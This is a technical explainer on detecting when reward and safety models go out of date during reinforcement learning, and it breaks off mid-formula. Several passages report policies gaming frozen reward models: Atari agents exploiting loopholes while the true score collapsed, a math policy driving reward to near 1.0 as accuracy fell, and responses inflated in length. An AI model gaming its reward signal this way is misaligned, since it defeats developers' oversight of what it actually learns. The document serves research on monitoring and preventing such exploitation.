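# When to retrain reward and safety models during reinforcement learning

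## How a reward or safety model goes out of date during training

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a number that rates the action, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. In a computer game, the rating can come from the score. But nobody has a formula for a faithful summary or a harmless answer to a medical question, and people could not rate every action in a training run with millions of them.

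Developers get around this by collecting a limited number of human judgements and training a second model to predict them. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. A safety model (some papers call it a cost model) predicts whether people would call the behaviour unsafe, or what its safety cost is. Much of what follows applies to both kinds, which are then called "scoring models".

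A reward or safety model is trained on people's judgements of the behaviour the policy produced at the time of labelling, but reinforcement learning is meant to change that behaviour. After enough training, the scoring model is rating behaviour unlike anything in its own training data, and its scores become unreliable. Developers then have to decide whether to pay for new judgements, when, and on which cases.

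### One pass through the loop

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agent began by imitating recorded human play. The researchers then cut the agent's play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, and showed an annotator two clips at a time. The annotator chose the better clip, rated the two equal, or marked the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded it. They used 500 such comparisons to train the first reward model, a small neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a number.

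Training then ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy played 100,000 steps and learned from the reward model's predicted rewards. The annotator then compared clips from that new play, the comparisons were added to a buffer with the older ones, and the reward model trained for another 6,250 batches drawn from the whole buffer. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps. Those comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the agent's experience, so for everything else the policy depended on the reward model's extrapolation. In most runs the annotator was a program that read the true game score, which saved human labor and let the researchers check the reward model against that score.

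*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual recipe for language models, which is shorter. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which of each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model (a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ). People label responses only once, before reinforcement learning starts, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

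### Pairwise preferences and safety labels

A comparison is not a score, so developers need a rule that connects the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a reward model scores one summary 2.0 and another 0.5, the formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a predicted 82% chance that a person prefers the first. Training minimises −log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator picks the first summary and 1.70 if they pick the second, in which case training pushes the scores strongly in the opposite direction. For the Atari clips, the same formula applies to the sum of the rewards over each clip.

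The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the level of a reward model's output means nothing by itself. Ibarz and colleagues had to rescale their model's output every 100,000 steps to keep training stable. Comparisons also give little information about the size of the gap between two rewards. A reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and the model can learn that the gaps differ only if other pairs happen to link the two cases.

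Safety labels often have a simpler form: unsafe (y = 1) or safe (y = 0). The safety model puts out a probability p that the behaviour is unsafe, and training minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss for answers that are right or wrong, and it works equally well for replies that are safe or unsafe. For example, if a chatbot reply recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner and an annotator marks it unsafe, a safety model that gave it p = 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it p = 0.1 incurs 2.30. The level of the score does have a meaning here, because about one in five of all replies that score 0.2 should turn out to be unsafe, and people can check this by counting.

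### Input shift and standard shift

A scoring model can go out of date because it receives different material, or because people have changed their minds about the same material.

Input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in what the scoring model has to rate while the correct judgements stay the same. For example, a reward model might be trained on three-sentence summaries, but the policy later starts writing each summary as one long sentence with many semicolons. People's opinion of such sentences hasn't changed, but the reward model has no training data on them.

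Standard shift (concept drift, in the narrow sense) is a change in what people would judge good or safe for the same input. Suppose a company decides in March that its chatbot must ask for a patient's age before naming a dose. A reply that names a dose without asking is now unsafe, even if annotators marked it safe in February. Someone has to correct or discard the labels that are now wrong, whereas under input shift the old labels are still correct but cover the wrong inputs. Standard shift can also happen when the policy does not change.

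Training causes input shift by design. Ackermann and colleagues give the argument in a few lines. Let L(θ; π) be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses drawn from policy π. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting policy π₁, and with unlimited labels they would find θ°, the best possible parameters for π₁. Some time later the policy is πᵢ. The best parameters for its responses are θ*, and by definition

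L(θ°; πᵢ) ≥ L(θ*; πᵢ).

The two sides are equal when πᵢ = π₁, which is typically true only at the first training step. Adding more labels on the old responses does not close the gap, because the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere and fits best where it has data. Enough data would close the gap for a model that could match human judgement exactly, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that no reward model can, which seems a safe assumption.

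The inequality leaves out the most serious problem, which is that the policy moves toward whatever scores high, including behaviour that scores high by mistake. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes how, when a policy writes proposals, reinforcement learning increasingly favours highly rated ones that the scoring model's original records may not cover. Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. A KL penalty slows the policy's movement, but it also slows the improvement that the developer wanted.

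A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on which pairs it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the true ranking of pairs from a given distribution, and points out that during reinforcement learning the model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts. A benchmark that uses other prompts and other models' outputs can so give a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy during training.

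### Relabelling, retraining and recomputing stored rewards

Developers have three remedies. Relabelling means collecting new human judgements on the policy's current behaviour. Retraining means updating the scoring model's parameters, with or without new human labels. Recomputing stored rewards means scoring old experience again with the updated model, which takes computation but no human time. Many papers also call this "relabelling", so relabelling a replay buffer (the store of past experience from which some algorithms learn) usually involves no human work.

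The Atari agents used all three. Annotators compared new clips, and the reward model was trained on those comparisons. The replay buffer held a million steps of past play without rewards, so the algorithm computed rewards with the current reward model each time it drew a batch. If the buffer had stored the original rewards, the policy would have kept learning from mistakes that the annotators had already corrected. Recomputing applies corrections to old experience, but the corrections themselves have to come from new comparisons. Algorithms that discard each batch of experience after use have no old rewards to recompute.

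A scoring model can use new labels without being retrained. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, the scoring model's prompt contains records of past results, which serve as labels in place of human judgments. Between segments of training, the method carries out highly rated proposals from the current policy and adds the measured outcomes to the records. The scoring model's parameters never change. The number of real trials depends only on how many proposals the method selects at each update, not on how many the policy samples during training.

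Retraining without new labels is more common because it avoids the cost of annotation. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between improving the policy under the reward model and updating the reward model on comparisons among the policy's own outputs. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the original human labels, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if a scoring model and a policy adapt to each other without any outside grounding, both can settle on the same shortcuts. This concern applies more strongly to comparisons built from the policy's outputs than to reweighted human labels, though reweighting adds no information beyond what the annotators saw.

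### Evidence from control tasks and games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop in a reward model's accuracy during training. Its system, HERON, replaces human annotators with a program. A person ranks the available signals by importance (for traffic lights, queue length comes before waiting time), and the program compares two stretches of behaviour on the top signal, moving down the list only when the two differ by less than a margin, normally one standard deviation. In the control and traffic tasks, the researchers had no good starting policy, so they updated the reward model repeatedly on samples from the current policy. The reward model's accuracy dropped sharply at time step 1,000, when the behaviour switched from random actions to a trained policy. The researchers plot the drop but don't report its size.

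The labelling rule stayed the same throughout, so this is purely input shift. The shift is also about as extreme as one could arrange. A language model that starts from sensible fine-tuned responses changes more gradually, and HERON's curve can't be used to estimate how fast its reward model would lose accuracy.

In the experiment people usually cite to show the harm of an outdated reward model, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run with the full label schedule and used it to train new agents from scratch. Although these agents had a finished reward model from the first step, they did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes in the frozen model, and the predicted reward climbed while the true game score collapsed.

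When the reward model kept learning, annotators could mark such tricks as bad once the tricks became a noticeable part of the agent's play. Scores still dipped temporarily in some of those runs, especially with noisy labels, but the researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen models.

This result is limited evidence about ordinary ageing, because the frozen model had learned from an entire successful run and failed because a fresh agent took a different route through the game. That failure is arguably more worrying than ageing, since it means that labels from one run may not protect the next. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of new labels from the effect of retraining, because the continually updated agents had both.

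### Measurements on language models

In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, Ackermann and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy on pairs drawn from the current policy. Accuracy started high but fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. They also compared a fixed reward model with one retrained twice during the run, using a one-billion-parameter language model that summarised Reddit posts. A larger reward model replaced human judges. The policy trained with the fixed reward model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% with retraining. Retraining used the same number of training samples and no new labels.

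Only part of that gain comes from the retraining, because the method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty forward each time. In a separate set of single runs, moving the anchor alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

*Cooper* (2025) reports a more dramatic failure. A policy trained on a static reward model reached about 58% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, then fell below 52% around training step 120, just as its reward jumped to nearly 1.0. These figures measure the policy's accuracy, so the reward model's decay is an inference, but it's hard to think of another explanation for a reward near 1.0 when about half the answers were wrong. When the reward model was trained alongside the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy didn't collapse. The final accuracy was 58.05%, barely above the static run's peak.

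Freezing a reward model sometimes does harm because of a single feature that the policy can exploit at scale. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) fits a reward to eight measurable features that separate human demonstrations from the policy's outputs. With the reward frozen, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the policy won 58.1% of comparisons against a standard instruction-tuned model. With the reward refitted during training, it won 85.8%. Removing length from the features nearly eliminated the difference, with the policy winning 83.7% of comparisons under a frozen reward and 84.6% under a refitted one.

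*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also finds better true reward when the reward model keeps adapting to the current policy's responses. But a reward model does not always go out of date during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward model against an answer key on all 25,600 samples that a policy produced in training. The gap between the reward and actual correctness stayed flat throughout, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's real accuracy. The model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same network. Correctness against an answer key is easier to score than taste or safety, and a longer run might have ended differently. Still, retraining on a fixed schedule would have added updates that this run showed no sign of needing.

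All these experiments hold the standard of judgement fixed, whether it is a game score, a larger model or an answer key. They therefore provide evidence about input shift, but don't test what happens when people's standards change.

### What a developer has to decide

Some scoring models go out of date within about a hundred steps and others last a whole run, so a developer needs a way to tell which case applies. The first step is to monitor a statistic that takes little compute to track during training and changes when the scoring model's error changes. The developer also needs a trigger, which is a rule that starts relabelling or retraining once the statistic meets a condition. The developer then has to choose which of the new behaviour to label, since annotators can review only a small fraction of it, and decide how to update the model with those labels. Finally, someone has to check that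 the new model is better than the old one on the policy's current behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues set the schedule for labelling and reward-model training in advance and did not use a trigger. The labelling rate fell to half its starting value by 5 million steps and to about an eleventh by the end. They picked clips uniformly at random and trained the reward model on the same number of batches each round. The labels could still lag behind the policy. When human contractors replaced the program that otherwise supplied labels, they worked through the clips about every six hours, and the policy played another 1.2 million steps in that time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead updates its scoring model at every training iteration, before that model scores anything new.

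The Atari researchers could use the game score for the final check. Chatbots have no equivalent score, so a developer must pay people to judge a random sample of the policy's current outputs.

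## Choosing the statistic to monitor

Developers usually monitor statistics computed from the scoring model's own predictions, so they need no new labels. These statistics measure different things, and some change even when the model still works correctly. The simplest case is a safety model that gives each reply a probability p of being unsafe.

### Entropy of a single model

Predictive entropy measures how close p is to even odds:

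H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a reward model, p is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer one response to another. The entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. The model has already computed p, so calculating the entropy takes almost no extra computation, and a developer can average it over every reply in a training batch. A rising average means that more of the policy's replies fall near the borderline of p = 0.5.

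A prediction of 0.5 may mean that annotators split evenly over such replies, as they might over a joke that half of them find cruel, or that the model has seen too few similar replies to do better. New labels help only in the second case. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) explains why a single model can't separate the two. Training selects one hypothesis and discards the others, so the model's prediction doesn't show how uncertain that choice was. Entropy also misses confident mistakes, since a wrong prediction of 0.99 has the same entropy as a correct one.

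### Label noise and model uncertainty

An ensemble keeps several of the candidates. Developers train K scoring models for the same task, usually with different random seeds, and compare their predictions for the same input. Let p now be the prediction of a randomly chosen member, and let y be a label that equals 1 with probability p. If E denotes the average over members, the overall chance that y = 1 is E[p]. Because y is always 0 or 1, y² = y, and

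Var(y) = E[p] − (E[p])².

Adding and subtracting E[p²] gives

Var(y) = (E[p] − E[p²]) + (E[p²] − (E[p])²) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The term E[p(1 − p)] is label noise, the variance a label would have even if p were exactly right. Var(p) is model uncertainty, which is ensemble disagreement computed on probabilities. Sale and colleagues derive the same split from the law of total variance and interpret it through squared prediction error. Knowing the true probability would reduce the expected squared error by Var(p) and leave E[p(1 − p)]. A safety model with more than two categories can use the method in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), which computes both terms for each category and sums each term across categories.

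Suppose five safety models all predict 0.5 for a reply. Each has p(1 − p) = 0.25 and the predictions don't vary, so label noise is 0.25 and model uncertainty is 0. Now suppose they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The values of p(1 − p) are 0.09, 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.17. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.08. The total is 0.25 both times, and so is the average prediction of 0.5, but only the spread-out predictions call for more labels. (The variance here divides by five. Many software packages divide by four, which gives 0.10, and then the parts no longer add up.)

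When the ensemble members agree on a prediction of 0.5, this indicates label noise only if they aren't all making the same mistake.

A threshold on the ensemble's average prediction can't distinguish label noise from disagreement among the ensemble's members. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that judges each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. They flagged a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average probability of the likelier verdict was below 0.95 or the standard deviation across members exceeded 0.005. They describe the 0.95 check as a measure of label noise, but the average prediction determines the total variance, so the check responds to disagreement as well. In their tests, the two checks together worked better than either alone.

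Many researchers split entropy instead of variance. The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions, which measures label noise, plus the mutual information, which measures model uncertainty. For the five spread-out predictions, the total of 1 bit splits into 0.74 bits of label noise and 0.26 bits of model uncertainty. Sale and colleagues prefer variance, citing Wimmer and colleagues' argument that the entropy split misestimates label noise whenever model uncertainty is present.

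Variance is less sensitive than mutual information to disagreement about rare harms, though. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) derives an approximation in which mutual information weights each label's variance by one over its average probability, so disagreement about an unlikely label counts for more. Suppose four safety models predict 0.01 and a fifth predicts 0.11. The variance is 0.0016, a fiftieth of the 0.08 in the earlier example, while the mutual information is 0.03 bits, about a ninth of the earlier 0.26. If most replies are safe, a developer who monitors variance needs a much lower threshold than the textbook examples suggest.

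*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) raises a different objection, that variance is largest when half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, rather than when every value of p is equally likely, which could be considered the state of least information. This seems harmless for deciding when to relabel, since flat contradiction between members is a good reason to ask a person.

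### Disagreement on rewards and on preferences

A reward model produces a score for each response, and an ensemble of K reward models produces K scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses their mean and standard deviation. Squaring the standard deviation gives the ensemble disagreement for response A:

u²(A) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ (rₖ(A) − r̄(A))², where r̄(A) is the mean score.

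This formula can show a large disagreement between models that make the same predictions, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. Suppose one reward model gives two summaries 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them 12.0 and 10.5. Both predict an 82% chance that people prefer the first summary, yet the formula gives a disagreement of 50 about its score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that each model's scores can shift by a different constant for every prompt without changing its fit to the labels. The paper adds a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))² for each labelled pair, which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. In the example, both models would move towards 0.75 and −0.75, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* includes a similar penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook this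 step. Safety models trained on labels for single replies don't need it, because the level of their output already has a meaning.

The penalty acts only on labelled pairs, so the constants could drift apart again on newer behaviour, which is exactly where a developer wants to measure disagreement. Comparing preference probabilities avoids the problem:

D(A, B) = Var over k of σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)).

Any constant that an ensemble member adds to both responses' scores cancels when the two are compared. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) computes the variance of this comparison across 100 ensemble members for pairs drawn from 16 responses to each prompt, and uses it to choose which pairs to label. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the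 pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." These examples come from the initial model, before it had learned from any labels, so the variance came from random differences between members, which have a larger effect when two responses differ in substance. As labels arrive, the variance falls for comparisons the model has learned to judge.

Preference probabilities also hide some disagreement. If one member puts the gap between two responses at 5 and another puts it at 10, their probabilities are almost equal, at 0.993 and 0.99995. But many reinforcement learning algorithms train on the score itself, so the difference between 5 and 10 can matter a lot. Disagreement on preferences therefore better indicates whether new comparisons would be informative, while disagreement on centred rewards better indicates how reliable the policy's training signal is.

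*RewardUQ* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also turn score disagreement into a range for the preference probability. They add a multiple of the standard deviation to one score, subtract it from the other, and apply σ. If the mean scores are 2.0 and 0.5 and the allowance is 0.5 each way, the probability ranges from 0.62 to 0.92. This calculation treats errors in the two scores as if they could always point in opposite directions. If two models gave the same response uncentred scores of 2.0 and 12.0, the range would run from almost 0 to almost 1, even though both models predict a probability of 0.82.

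Some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each score without an ensemble. *RewardUQ* classifies that variance as label noise, so a high value doesn't indicate that more labels would help.

### Building the ensemble

Useful ensemble members fit the existing labels about equally well but differ where labels are missing. To get such members, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data resembling the training labels, the 25 models had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size.

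The models disagreed on other outputs. Given 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored different ones highest more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. The researchers also sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models with the same one.

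This is good evidence that ensemble disagreement responds to input shift, provided developers measure it on the policy's current outputs. Measuring it on held-out data from the original label collection would not have revealed the shift. The evidence is weaker on how much accuracy has fallen, because a given drop in agreement doesn't correspond to a known drop in accuracy.

An ensemble of K separate networks takes roughly K times as much memory and compute for training and scoring as a single network. If the networks use different pretraining seeds, pretraining must also be repeated for each one. Few developers will commit those resources for a large model. They can reduce the compute used for scoring by training the policy with a single reward model and running the whole ensemble only on a sample of the policy's current outputs.

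To save memory and compute, ensemble members usually share one large network, called the backbone, and each has its own small output layer, or head. With M parameters in the backbone and L in a linear head, k members need M + kL parameters instead of k(M + L) (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, 2024). The backbone runs once per response, however many heads there are. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten linear heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the whole ensemble took up about 9.34 GB on disk. Asghari and colleagues put 100 larger heads on a nine-billion-parameter model and still added well under 5% to the parameter count. Duan and colleagues found that performance improved with the number of heads and levelled off at about 32.

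Heads on a shared backbone can become too similar. If the backbone is frozen and the heads are linear, heads trained for long enough on the same labels would tend towards the same solution, and their disagreement would vanish everywhere. To prevent this, Duan and colleagues and *RewardUQ* penalise each head for moving far from its random starting values, while Asghari and colleagues add a small network with fixed random weights to each trained head. Both methods leave random differences between heads that only labels can cancel, so disagreement stays high on behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data, which is what a developer wants to detect. However, no head can respond to a feature that the shared backbone fails to represent.

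*RewardUQ* compares heads with three alternatives:

- **Adapters.** Each member gets its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to the backbone's layers. Members can then differ in how they process the text, at a higher cost than heads.
- **Dropout.** A single network scores the response several times with random parts switched off, and the spread of the scores serves as the disagreement. Each extra score needs another pass through the part of the network after the dropout.
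- **A Bayesian linear head.** One head replaces the ensemble. If z is the backbone's numerical representation of a response, the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H adds up the outer products of the differences between the two responses in each labelled pair, plus a constant on the diagonal.

In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, reversing every annotator's choice doesn't change H. The last method therefore measures how well the labelled comparisons cover a given kind of response, which is close to measuring input shift directly.

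None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* was consistently best. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when that backbone had already been trained as a reward model, and did worse than adapters and dropout when it was a general-purpose language model. *RewardUQ* tests the methods on a fixed benchmark, not during reinforcement learning, so its rankings are only indirect evidence about which method would detect an outdated reward model soonest. Heads on a backbone already trained for reward modelling seem a reasonable default, mostly because they take little compute.

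### Outcome dispersion

Outcome dispersion measures how much results vary within the policy's own behaviour. For one prompt x, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines it as the variance of the reward model's scores over responses y that the policy would give:

V(x) = Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent responses to the same prompt. In a control task, the equivalent is the variance of total reward or safety cost across episodes. If outcomes are simply safe or unsafe and a fraction q is unsafe, the variance is q(1 − q), so a rise from 1% to 10% unsafe takes it from about 0.01 to 0.09. An algorithm that already samples several responses per prompt gets this statistic for free.

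Ensemble disagreement is the variance in the scores that different models give the same response, while outcome dispersion is the variance in the scores that one model gives different responses to the same prompt. Suppose a policy gives two polite replies and two rude ones to a prompt, and all five members of an ensemble score them 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Dispersion is 0.16, but disagreement is zero because the models agree on every reply. If the policy instead gives the same reply four times and the members score it 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, disagreement is 0.08 and the dispersion of the average score is zero. A developer who relabelled only when dispersion was high would pay for labels in the first case, where the models may need none, and would not collect them in the second, where the models disagree.

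A fall in dispersion matters because the policy learns from differences in reward. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that when all sampled attempts get the same return, the policy gradient (the direction training adjusts the policy) contains no information about which action was better. Some training methods therefore drop prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. *MMR1* (2025) proves, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, that expected improvement on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance for that prompt.

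Score dispersion can fall because the policy now answers every sampled prompt well. It can also fall because the policy repeats one style of answer, or has found a trick that always scores near the maximum. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), so a mean of 0.99 limits the variance to 0.0099. If scores in the failed *Cooper* run lay between 0 and 1, dispersion must have collapsed when the reward jumped to nearly 1.0.

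A rise in variance is just as ambiguous. The policy may be trying new behaviour, or it may have started to exploit a loophole in some episodes, which then score far above the rest. The variance of safety scores might also rise while their average stays the same, because an agent that used to behave moderately well in every episode now alternates between excellent and dangerous ones.

The measured dispersion can also change with the scale of the scores or the mix of prompts. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so developers have to put the old and new reward models on the same scale before comparing dispersion across a retraining. The variance across a whole batch includes differences between prompts, so a batch with an unusual mix of easy and hard questions will look more dispersed even if nothing else has changed. Averaging V(x) over a fixed set of prompts avoids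 this.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives the strongest argument for monitoring dispersion. Its main theorem shows that policy-gradient training needs time at least of the order of V^(−1/3) to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. This bound applies to increases in both the reward model's score and the true reward. If V falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time grows tenfold. The proof shows that low variance shrinks both the gradient and the higher derivatives, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

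The bound doesn't include accuracy. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score, and a second theorem uses this to show that training with a perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can also be fast with a model that ranks almost everything wrongly, if it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models leads to faster training can depend on the starting policy. By extension, a frozen reward model might separate responses well early in a run and poorly later, although the theorem compares starting policies and doesn't follow one policy over time.

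The proofs assume exact gradients and very small learning steps. The second and third theorems also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. The experiments use ordinary language models. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They then trained five reward models on preference data in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts came with responses from the starting policy. They made a sixth model, perfectly accurate but with low variance, by compressing the true reward's scores while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the policy with each for six epochs, in three separate runs.

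| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfectly accurate, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model, and all of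 these correlations are imprecise because the comparison included so few reward models.

Labels on the policy's own responses doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, so low variance can be a sign that a reward model's labels cover the wrong behaviour. But all five learned models had more variance than the true reward, so higher variance doesn't necessarily mean a model is closer to the truth. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, no matching rise in true reward. With long enough training on a learned reward model, the true reward also levels off sooner and may fall. Healthy variance therefore shows that the policy can learn quickly from the reward model, which is dangerous if the reward model is wrong.

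### Matching the statistic to the question

Disagreement on probabilities or preferences is the most useful of these statistics for deciding whether to buy labels, because it is the only one meant to isolate the uncertainty that labels can reduce. Dispersion is worth plotting beside it, since it is easy to compute and shows whether the policy still has something to learn from. None of the statistics can detect standard shift without new labels, because every member of an ensemble trained on the old labels will still approve replies that the new standard forbids, so disagreement will not increase.

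| Statistic | Question it answers | Extra cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy of one model | How often are predictions close to even odds? | Almost none | Mixes label noise with model uncertainty |
| Mean of p(1 − p) across an ensemble | How much would labels vary even if the probabilities were right? | An ensemble | Mistakes shared by all members can look like noise |
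| Variance of p across an ensemble | Would more safety labels on this behaviour change the predictions? | An ensemble | Small in absolute terms for rare harms |
| Variance of preference probabilities | Would more comparisons change which response the model prefers? | An ensemble and pairs of responses | Hides disagreement about large gaps |
| Variance of centred rewards | How uncertain is the score that trains the policy? | An ensemble and a centring penalty | Arbitrary constants can inflate it |
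| Dispersion across responses to one prompt | Does the reward model separate the responses that this policy gives? | Several responses per prompt | Says nothing about whether the separation is correct |
| Dispersion across episodes | How consistent are the policy's results? | Almost none | Changes with the mix of tasks |

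## Setting the rule that triggers retraining

Ensemble disagreement varies from batch to batch even when the scoring model works well, so a trigger has to distinguish a lasting rise from ordinary noise. Quality-control engineers wrote rules for making this distinction to decide when a machine needed adjusting. Researchers who study data streams (inputs that keep arriving, such as sensor readings) later adapted those rules to machine learning.

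Suppose a developer samples 1,000 replies from the policy after each batch of training and averages the ensemble's disagreement over them. While the scoring model works well, the average is about 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across batches. Later the average rises to 0.030 and stays there.

### Fixed thresholds and control limits

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the latest value xₜ exceeds a number c that the developer chose in advance. Choosing c is hard because a disagreement of 0.04 could correspond to an error rate of 1% in one scoring model and 20% in another. Developers have to guess c unless they have human labels from several points in an earlier run, in which case they can plot accuracy against disagreement and set c where accuracy becomes unacceptable.

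A control limit replaces the guess with a measurement of normal variation:

1. Record the statistic during a baseline period when the scoring model works well, usually just after its training.
2. Compute the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of those values.
3. Raise an alarm when xₜ > μ₀ + 3σ₀.

In the example, the limit is 0.020 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.035. Without noise, the rise to 0.030 would never cause an alarm, although disagreement has gone up by half.

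The limit's accuracy also depends on the number of baseline batches. A standard deviation estimated from ten batches is typically off by about a quarter, so a nominal three-sigma limit may actually be at 2.3 or 3.7 standard deviations. If batch averages follow a normal distribution, a limit at 2.3 produces a false alarm every 90 batches on average, and a limit at 3.7 produces one every 9,000. Fifty baseline batches reduce the typical error to about a tenth.

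The Drift Detection Method (DDM) applies control limits to the error rate. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) give the formulas in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*. After i labelled cases, DDM computes the fraction of wrong predictions, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a change when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. For example, if p_min was 10%, recorded after 1,000 cases, DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches 11.9% and declares a change at 12.8%.

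DDM needs a label for every case, so it can't be used on most of a policy's output. But a developer can set two levels for any statistic. At the lower warning level, the developer could buy a small number of audit labels, and only the higher level would start a full round of relabelling and retraining.

### Adding up small deviations

A control limit considers each batch alone and ignores the fact that the previous five were also high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the deviations up. It starts at S₀ = 0 and then computes

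Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k).

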